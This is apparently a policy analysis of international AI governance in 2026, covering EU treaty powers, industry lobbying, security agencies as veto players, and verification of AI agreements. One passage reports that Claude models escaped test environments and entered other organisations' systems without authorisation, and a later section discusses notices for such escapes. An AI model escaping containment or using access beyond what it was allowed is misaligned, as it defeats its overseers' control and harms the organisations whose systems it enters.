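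An agreement that went further than the Act, for example by licensing or pausing the training of frontier models, would reopen the argument of 2023. The Commission could not easily propose one without a new mandate, and France and Germany would need only two more governments to block it. But their positions may have changed now that models are much more capable. France, for example, once worried mainly about Mistral's growth but might now worry more about attacks on its hospitals and banks.

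### Which AI agreements the EU could join

Under the 2026 decision on the Framework Convention, the EU and its member states should assess the division of powers separately for each new agreement, so the decision does not settle who may conclude the next AI treaty. The table applies the existing rules to some plausible agreements.

| Agreement | How the EU could take part | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
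| Non-binding statement or dialogue | Alone, with the Council's approval | Article 218 does not require Parliament's consent |
| Testing and incident reports for commercial models | Alone | The AI Act already has rules on both |
| Pause in developing frontier models | Probably with every member state | The Act largely exempts research before release |
| Limits on exports of chipmaking machines | Disputed | Trade is an EU power, but national governments grant licences and invoke security |
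| Inspections of both commercial and military AI | With every member state | Defence remains national |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Could not join in any useful sense | Only France, among EU members, has them |

The entry on a pause is the least certain. The EU could strengthen its claim by first passing a law on the development of frontier models, since common rules on the subject would give it exclusive competence. The Council can also let the EU act alone where competence is shared, though national governments often insist on signing for themselves.

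An agreement that both the EU and its members must ratify is called a mixed agreement. Each member ratifies under its own constitution, so a single national parliament can prevent full ratification. The process can be slow. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in October 2016, and the French Senate voted against ratifying it in March 2024. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but provisional application covers only matters within the EU's competence. Provisionally applying an AI agreement would therefore not give inspectors access to a member state's military laboratory.

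Negotiators can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing an agreement in two. In a case about a trade deal with Singapore, the Commission argued that the EU could conclude the whole deal alone, and Parliament broadly agreed. All the other parties to the case disagreed (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016). In 2017 the Court found that the EU could not conclude some investment provisions without the member states. The EU then put investment protection into a separate agreement and brought the trade part into force without national ratifications. An AI treaty could also be split, with commercial models in one text and military systems in another. That would speed up the commercial agreement, but it would be a poor solution for a country mainly concerned about European military AI.

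The EU may also be unable to join a treaty on a subject it controls. *EU External Relations* (2015) notes that some conventions admit only states. In labour law, the Council deals with this by authorising member states to ratify international conventions on the EU's behalf. If the United States and China wrote an AI safety treaty open only to states, the Council would have to do the same for that treaty, and all 27 national ratification procedures would apply even to rules the EU could otherwise have accepted alone.

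## Technology companies and national negotiating positions

Companies have no vote on an international agreement, but they can lobby to enlarge or shrink the win-set, the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home. AI companies can do this by changing what officials want, by making a position likely to lose votes at the next election, or by supplying the expertise that negotiators use to write the terms. They can also withhold the cooperation that a government needs to carry out a deal.

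AI companies are informal ratifiers, like the trade unions in Putnam's example of an austerity programme, because they can withhold cooperation without anyone else's consent. Their other forms of influence depend on how politicians and voters respond, since an official can ignore a company's arguments and a senator can win despite its election spending.

Governments may depend on AI companies for the information they need to comply with an international agreement. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the United States had promised to notify China of such cases, officials would have depended largely on what Anthropic told them. A law could compel the company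 to report, but investigators would still need its engineers to explain the records.

This veto is weaker than the Senate's. A company that openly refused to cooperate would invite legislation and might lose government contracts. The veto is strongest when an agreement requires information that only the company holds.

### What each kind of company could gain or lose

AI companies don't all want the same agreement. Closed-model developers sell access to their models but keep the weights secret, while open-weight developers publish theirs. The table lists each group's predicted interests, based only on its business.

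| Company | Export limits on chips | Inspections | Reporting rules | Pause in frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Lose foreign sales | May have to build monitoring into chips | Few costs, unless they must report buyers | Lose orders for training chips |
| Closed-model developers | Gain if foreign rivals get fewer chips | Risk exposing secrets | Modest costs, heavier for small rivals | Leaders keep their lead but delay new products |
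| Open-weight developers | Depends on which side of the limit they are | Less to hide, though training methods stay secret | Cannot see what others do with their models | Those behind cannot catch up |
| Cloud providers | More chips at home, fewer customers abroad | Inspectors enter their data centres | May have to identify large customers | Lose training customers |
| Businesses that use AI | Little direct effect | Risk exposing customers' data | Learn about dangerous faults | Keep current models but wait for better ones |

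Large companies often fall into several categories. Google designs chips, rents out computing and develops both closed and open-weight models, so its lobbyists have to weigh the interests of these businesses against each other. Every company's position on a pause also depends on whether foreign competitors would have to stop too.

### Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has an interest in selling to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued in public and in meetings with Trump that such limits would push Chinese developers towards chips from Huawei, a Chinese competitor. In July the administration agreed to license the H20. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of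 the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

The government changed its position after the company pressed it, which is better evidence of influence than an unchanged position would be. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the July decision was part of a trade arrangement covering Chinese rare-earth magnets. The decision may therefore have been a Level I concession that Trump would have made without Huang's lobbying. Some of Trump's advisers also already believed that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

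Nvidia lobbied for chip sales to China with or without an agreement on AI, which complicated the work of anyone negotiating one. American negotiators can offer chips in return for Chinese promises only while China cannot get the chips otherwise. Trump allowed H200 sales to China in return for a government share of the revenue, and so gave away part of a possible side payment without obtaining a promise on AI safety. Few Chinese orders followed, a problem Nvidia could not solve by lobbying Washington.

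Other companies mostly behaved as the table predicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls. Microsoft and Amazon, the largest American cloud providers, supported a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority for chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of its annual defence bill. Nvidia also objected in August 2025 to proposals for remote "kill switches" in chips. It later developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are, so its resistance to monitoring depended on who would control the monitoring.

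Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). His departure followed reports that he may have had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy (Ruwitch, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, 2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

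AsiaOne reported that the H200 was still available under licence. The timing suggests that the scandal weakened Nvidia's position, though officials may already have been preparing the restrictions. Much of the company's influence had depended on Huang's personal access to the president, which his successor did not automatically inherit.

### Election spending in 2026

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future, one of two super PAC networks that fought over AI in 2026, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and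 Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses, so the table above gives no reason to expect their executives to finance opposing sides. Beliefs about the danger, or about which rules each company could accept, must also matter.

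AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million of this in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety who was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Stan puts the spending on Bores slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

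After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

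Safe seats also make a lobby look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, whose methods the AI networks copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The earlier *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races called. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency companies, so these results only partly reflect on AI.

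It was also a bad year for Republicans generally, and many of the losing candidates might have lost without any help from AI companies. But a threat can influence politicians who believe it could decide elections, even if it doesn't, and White argues that the cryptocurrency lobby's power in Congress depends largely on this fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The threat is even weaker for most of the senators elected in November, who don't face the voters again until 2032.

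Both networks campaigned mainly on domestic regulation, so the results provide little direct evidence about a treaty. They are more relevant to an agreement in which the United States would promise compulsory testing, because that promise would require the kind of federal law that donors to Leading the Future and Public First disagree about.

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Companies helped shape the EU's negotiating position before there was much to negotiate. The AI Act now largely determines what the Commission can accept in international negotiations, so companies that influenced the Act in 2022 and 2023 also influenced the EU's later win-set.

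Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper the previous year arguing that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model should not automatically count as "high-risk". The final Act does not classify them that way, though it places separate duties on the most capable models. Mistral, the French developer, opposed binding rules on the models themselves, and its lobbyists included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and shareholder. The Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they are among the most capable, which is roughly what an open-weight developer would want.

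Businesses that use AI were divided. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, complained in an open letter that Parliament's draft would make Europe less competitive. An association of smaller digital companies wanted developers of large models to take on more of the duties, because a small company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot easily examine how the model works.

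The French government's position in November 2023 closely resembled Mistral's, but French officials had their own reasons to want a national AI champion and might have opposed the rules anyway. Mistral's supporters had hoped to protect an independent, open-weight alternative. In February 2024, however, weeks after ambassadors approved the Act, the company launched its most capable model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

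### An appeal in New York and an accord in Washington

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France convened. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, spoke by video. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman called for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about them, ABC News reported.

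These requests fit the interests of leading closed-model developers, who already test their models and would find common standards less burdensome than small competitors would. Amodei and Altman may also believe their warnings about the danger, and the requests are consistent with either motive. Both men promised to slow down if necessary, but each of their companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

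The companies' own government rejected global attempts to regulate AI, as Trump had told the UN General Assembly a day earlier. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband was more receptive, saying that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards.

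Two days after the appeal, the United States and China announced their channel for communicating about incidents, which resembles one of Altman's requests. But Bessent's and He Lifeng's teams had already discussed AI on 20 September, so the speeches probably came too late to put the subject on the agenda. Company experts may have influenced the agenda earlier in private.

The accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with the leaders of six companies was more welcome to his administration. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to control risks internally, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the results to an independent board committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the company leaders had drafted the principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*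 (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). This is a clear case of lobbying through expertise, because the people subject to the rules wrote them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The signatories did not agree on what came next. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

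The accord has two gaps that would matter in an agreement with China. First, the auditors report to company boards, so the American government could not pass their findings to Beijing unless the companies shared them with officials too. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", which might close this gap if the companies gave them the audit results. Second, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although inspectors checking a limit on training would need access to their data centres.

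### When industry and government already agree

The accord shows how hard it is to prove influence. Trump and many of the companies opposed compulsory rules, and the resulting agreement was voluntary. The companies may have persuaded him, or he may have invited them because they shared his view. Counting meetings or lobbying expenses doesn't show which happened, because lobbyists can spend heavily on officials who already agree with them.

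Better evidence would show what officials wanted before a company approached them and whether they changed their minds afterwards. It would also include cases where a government rejected a position that industry favoured, as the United States did in digital-trade policy.

Since 2019 the United States had proposed rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect the flow of data across borders, restrict laws that require companies to store data locally, and limit governments' power to demand software source code. Large technology companies strongly supported these rules, and similar ones were already part of the US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. On 25 October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for the proposals. The office of Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, said that Congress and regulators needed room to debate how to regulate technology at home.

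The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the decision, as did Ron Wyden, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, who thought it would help China. Elizabeth Warren and other critics of the large technology companies welcomed it because they had warned that the rules could obstruct privacy and competition laws. People who wanted regulators to examine AI systems also worried about the source-code rule, although such rules usually contain exceptions for specific investigations. In July 2024 the WTO talks produced a text without the three disputed protections, but the United States still did not support it.

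Industry had expertise, money and years of agreement with officials, but it lost once a competing domestic coalition gained influence over the negotiator. The companies also had no cooperation to withhold. The proposed rules restrained governments and required nothing of the companies, so Tai could drop them without help from Google or Amazon. An agreement on AI inspections would give the companies a stronger position because inspections would depend on their cooperation.

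### How chemical companies came to support inspections

The American chemical industry used its political power to help the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The treaty bans chemical weapons and opens civilian plants to international inspectors, who might see valuable trade secrets. Industry experts advised the negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections. The finished treaty included detailed confidentiality rules and allowed plants to protect sensitive equipment during some visits.

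Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states could no longer trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty from April 2000. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American lobby, warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. In Putnam's terms, the trade ban worsened the no-agreement outcome for companies that might otherwise have opposed the treaty.

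The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Industry support made it harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business. Support from prominent retired generals and Clinton's concessions to Republican senators also helped the treaty pass. American pharmaceutical companies took the opposite position on inspections for biological weapons.

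Chemical companies could support the Chemical Weapons Convention because hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons. Frontier models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a long pause would cost them far more than the convention cost pesticide makers. They could more easily support common tests and incident reports, particularly if they can help design the confidentiality rules.

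Negotiators could also copy the restriction on trade with outsiders. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined an AI agreement whose members sold advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to one another, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the United States to join, because American companies rely on factories and equipment in those countries. But those governments would first have to risk a serious dispute with Washington. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence against China or North Korea, and the Netherlands depends on it through NATO.

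## Defence and intelligence agencies as veto players

In April 1930 Japan signed the London Naval Treaty, which limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the leading naval powers. The treaty gave Japan less than its naval staff had wanted: about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers instead of 70 percent, almost 70 percent overall instead of the full 70, and 52,700 tons of submarines instead of 78,000. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms because he wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States.

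Putnam mentions Japan's ratification of the 1930 London Naval Treaty in one sentence, as an example of ratification that was not democratic. The constitution put the armed forces under the emperor's supreme command, and Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the cabinet therefore could not settle the size of the fleet without the staff's consent. Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government replied that it only had to hear the staff's advice. Katō resigned in June, and the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, approved the text on 1 October. Hamaguchi had softened the navy's opposition by promising money for ships and aircraft that the treaty did not limit.

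Six weeks later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. Officers who had opposed the treaty gained control of the navy and forced out many who had supported it. In December 1934, less than five years after the naval staff failed to block ratification, Japan gave notice that it would leave the older Washington treaty on battleships, and neither treaty bound Japan after the end of 1936.

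### Legal and practical vetoes

A veto player is a person or body that must consent, in law or in practice, before a policy can change. Katō claimed a legal veto but lost the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have no legal veto, since the president can overrule their advice and dismiss their heads. But they can make an agreement so politically damaging or so hard to carry out that a president gives up on it.

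One way defence and intelligence agencies can block an agreement is by controlling the technical evidence. When the Senate considered the nuclear test ban in October 1999, the directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories testified that they could not guarantee that warheads would stay reliable indefinitely without testing. Few senators could contradict them. Classification also prevents outsiders from checking an agency's objection.

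Leaks can also damage a treaty's prospects. In the summer of 1979, while the Senate was examining the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles, a leak revealed that American intelligence had identified a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The unit had been there since the 1960s, but the uproar delayed the treaty for weeks, and President Jimmy Carter shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An agency can also delay, or refuse to open its own sites to inspectors.

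An agency's objections to an agreement do not make it a veto player if the leader shares them. A president who dislikes a treaty may cite the Pentagon's objections as a reason to reject it. The best evidence of a veto is a case in which the leader wanted an agreement and the agency stopped it.

### The transparency dilemma

Inspectors have to see enough to know whether a country is keeping its promises, but what they see may also help their own government attack that country or copy its technology. If any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose too much, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff is a main reason arms control is rare.

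The fear that inspections can be used for spying has some basis. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. In January 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

Inspections of AI could expose three kinds of secret. Records from a military data centre might show what the armed forces can do. A test of a model's hacking skills might reveal which weaknesses an intelligence agency uses. And someone who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas an inspector who looks at a missile does not come away with a working copy.

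Nuclear scientists have tried to get around the problem with an "information barrier". Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. An equivalent for AI might confirm that a data centre had stayed below a computing limit without showing what it had computed. But both governments would have to trust the device, and the three parties never used the nuclear version under an agreement.

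### What the agencies could accept

Neither American nor Chinese security agencies have published detailed positions on AI verification, so the following is inferred from their duties and from older agreements.

Declarations would probably be the easiest form of transparency. Each government could list its large civilian data centres and the number of chips in them. Satellites can already photograph most of these buildings, so a list would reveal little. Declaring military sites would be harder. Agencies might agree to declare the total computing power at these sites but not their locations, though the other side would then have no simple way to check the figure.

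Inspectors at a data centre could count chips and measure electricity use without touching the computers. To find out whether someone was training a prohibited model, they would need usage records or samples of the computation, which are much more sensitive. Some commercial cloud companies also run classified systems for American agencies. If inspectors were barred from the areas housing those systems, a government could hide a prohibited project there.

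China worries about backdoors in American chips and would also worry about a monitoring device inside them, and American officials would distrust a Chinese-made device for the same reason. Nuclear verification experts have proposed that the host supply several identical devices, and that the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. This makes tampering risky, but it doesn't help if both devices contain a flaw that only one side knows about, and intelligence agencies look for such flaws as part of their job.

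Incident notification requires the fewest concessions from the agencies, provided that the notices are short. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile tests at least 24 hours ahead, but did not have to explain what they were testing. A notice about AI could similarly state when a model escaped, which systems it reached and whether anyone had contained it. Explaining how it got into those systems would be more useful to the recipient, but might disclose a software flaw. The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal such flaws or keep them for intelligence use. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking and eavesdropping service, runs the secretariat for that procedure.

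### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add them, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft of about 210 pages.

Governments would have had to declare their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some facilities for defence against germ weapons. A new international body would have chosen declared sites at random and, with two weeks' notice, sent small teams to visit for about two days. The host would have decided how much the visitors could see. If one country accused another of cheating, inspectors could have investigated the suspected site more intrusively, but only after a majority of the body's executive council voted for it.

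President Bill Clinton had called for an inspection system in his 1998 State of the Union address. His departments never agreed on how intrusive it should be, and American negotiators spent much of the next three years asking for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits. Under President George W. Bush, a review by several agencies recommended rejecting the draft. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support it and that no changes to the text could fix it.

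Mahley objected that the visits would not catch cheats, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons and a country can clean it quickly. He also said that the visits would endanger American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information, and that the protocol might weaken export controls on dangerous materials. In September The New York Times described three secret American projects. The CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials considered all three legal defensive research. The newspaper reported that the wish to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft.

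Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments and many arms control specialists, replied that the safeguards were sufficient. The host could cover equipment, close off rooms or offer other evidence instead of access. Britain had run trial inspections at its own facilities and concluded that it could protect their secrets. Critics of the American decision also pointed out that Mahley's own delegation had requested some of the weaknesses he complained about.

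The safeguards addressed the objection about secrecy better than the one about cheating, because a host that could deny visitors access to protect a legitimate laboratory could also do so to protect a weapons programme. Supporters thought the visits would still make cheating harder, because a violator would need a convincing cover story that matched its declarations and whatever foreign intelligence agencies knew. American officials judged that this modest gain was not worth the exposure. They were comparing the protocol with having no agreement, in which case the United States would keep its own satellites, spies and secrets and so would lose less than countries without them.

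The July 2001 decision is weak evidence of an agency veto, because Bush and his appointees distrusted the protocol too. The deadlock under Clinton is stronger evidence, because he had publicly asked for inspections, which the convention still lacks, but his own departments kept him from offering firm terms.

### When agencies want the information

Agencies can also promote an agreement if they expect to learn more from it than they reveal. In 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that without the New START treaty the United States would quickly lose insight into Russian forces, and that planning would become more complicated and expensive. The treaty also let Russia inspect American forces, but officers from both countries had been visiting each other's bases since the 1990s and knew how to protect sensitive information.

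The nuclear laboratories, whose directors hurt the test ban's chances in 1999, had helped bring an earlier treaty into force. The 1974 treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from the laboratories used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

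An AI agreement might win American agencies' support in the same way if it gave them information they could not get by spying, such as how much computing power a Chinese military laboratory uses. A list of commercial data centres visible from space would be of very little use to them. The information that would attract one side's agencies is therefore often what the other side's agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security, most want to hide.

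### Expertise and authority in Washington

Responsibility for advanced AI is divided among several American agencies. The last column of the table is inferred from their roles.

| Body | Relevant expertise | Role in 2026 | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, part of the Defense Department | Hacking, code-breaking and computer security | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Results of classified tests |
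| Rest of the Defense Department | Military uses of AI | Writes rules for autonomous weapons | Changes to operating procedures |
| Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Nuclear weapons, supercomputers and verification equipment | The department helps companies secure data centres and AI technology | Technical support for a verification plan |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests of commercial models | Works with companies under voluntary agreements | Its testing methods |
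| Treasury Department | Finance and sanctions | Talks to China about AI; helps lead the review of new models | Progress in the talks |

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, strengthened the NSA's position. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA determines which models are powerful enough for the voluntary 30-day review. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order did not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing models since the Biden administration.

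The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, but also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

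This gives the United States more control over its companies than the order alone suggests, which could help it keep a promise to China. But it also makes compliance harder to demonstrate. If the threshold for a dangerous model is classified, American negotiators cannot tell Chinese officials what it is or prove that the United States enforced it. CAISI's unclassified tests would be easier to share, and the companies already know them.

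### Whether the gap matters more than mistrust

Asia Society argues that the people who can evaluate models are not the officials with power. This "expertise-authority gap" describes Washington less well after the June order. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly. That may undervalue CAISI, but on hacking, at least, the NSA now has both the expertise and the authority. The remaining gap is between the NSA and the Treasury officials who talk to Beijing. Treasury's part in designing the review gives it a formal way to ask the NSA for advice, but not to make the NSA disclose anything to China.

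A gap of this kind can explain why the 2026 understandings are vague. Senior officials can quickly agree to report "incidents", but the word has to be defined by people who have investigated some. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposed bringing more scientists into unofficial and semi-official talks, with American national laboratories helping to run them. Camp and Bachman wrote it for Sandia National Laboratories, which would help run the talks and so has an interest in the proposal, but the laboratories have long experience of this work.

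The gap explains much less about inspections. Some of the agencies that objected to the protocol in 2001 ran biodefence laboratories, and they used their expertise to argue against visits. The 1988 experiment put experts in charge of a technical problem, but only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to work together. Better contact between testers and officials could therefore produce shared definitions and tests fairly soon, but it would not persuade the NSA or its Chinese counterparts to admit each other's inspectors.

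### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva on certain conventional weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed such negotiations, but the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the underlying convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

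*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then an instrument of no settled legal status. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates in the corridors remarked that Russia was playing a two-level game.

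Russia and the United States each had a veto at Level I, but it is much less clear whether an agency had one at Level II. The Russian delegation's claim that it had no instructions might reflect resistance in the defence ministry, but President Vladimir Putin may have opposed the talks himself, or the delegation may have made the claim as a tactic.

The American case looks more like presidential policy than a military veto. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI because it feared the resolution could lead to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Trump has made the same objection to civilian rules. At an earlier round in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got the draft's requirement for human review of AI-selected targets removed, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI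 safeguards* (2026) reported, citing The Washington Post.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"; 谭, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, points out that a 2023 Pentagon directive contained provisions similar to those the diplomats deleted, so American forces had already operated under comparable rules for three years. Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June, so the Pentagon may have wanted to stay free to change these rules. It can relax its own directive more easily than a rule that Russia and China can invoke against it. Two days before the Geneva decision, Trump and Xi had reached their oral understanding on human involvement in military AI, which each country's armed forces were left to interpret.

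### The NSA and cryptography research

During 2026 AI companies told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing quickly on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank payments, messages and state secrets. The NSA then asked them to pause this work. According to sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, Google largely stopped its cryptography research in November and Anthropic had been holding back since October. The report adds that OpenAI also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention a pause, but said that the two companies had restricted access to their findings and were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when.

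The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would do the research instead. Some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Sam Altman, whose company would have to comply, thought the government was right to make these decisions.

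If the reports are correct, the NSA had enough influence, without a new law, to persuade three of the world's leading AI companies to halt a line of research. This suggests that the American government could carry out a narrow pause agreed with China, at least on a subject that its security agencies consider dangerous. The episode does not show that the NSA could block an agreement the president wanted, because the administration supported the request and the White House publicised the companies' statement.

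The secrecy would still be a problem for an agreement. Chinese officials could not know that American companies had paused, and one reason for the request was fear that China would steal the results. The NSA did warn the public about weak encryption on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. But it would have a reason not to tell Beijing the details through the new incident channel, because its work includes reading Chinese communications, and a specific warning could help China protect them.

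## Tying hands: domestic constraint as bargaining power

Opposition at home makes an agreement harder to reach, but it can also improve the terms a government gets. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition) that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Putnam restated it in terms of win-sets. He argued that other governments can push around a negotiator who could get almost anything approved at home, while one with a small win-set can reply that parliament would never accept the proposal.

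The argument has five premises, and it fails in a different way without each of them.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The constraint is real | The other side may call the bluff, and the negotiator must give way or lose a deal that could have passed |
| The other side can see it | The other side may hold out for terms that cannot pass |
| The negotiator cannot remove it | The other side asks the negotiator to remove it |
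| Some deal would be acceptable to both sides | The talks fail |
| The other side prefers that deal to none | The other side walks away |

The third premise is doubtful for many AI agreements. If a president said that a certain promise could never get 67 votes in the Senate, Chinese negotiators could ask for the same promise as a political commitment, which needs no vote. Foreign governments also sometimes try to limit domestic constraints by insisting that, before talks begin, a negotiator secure enough freedom at home to make concessions.

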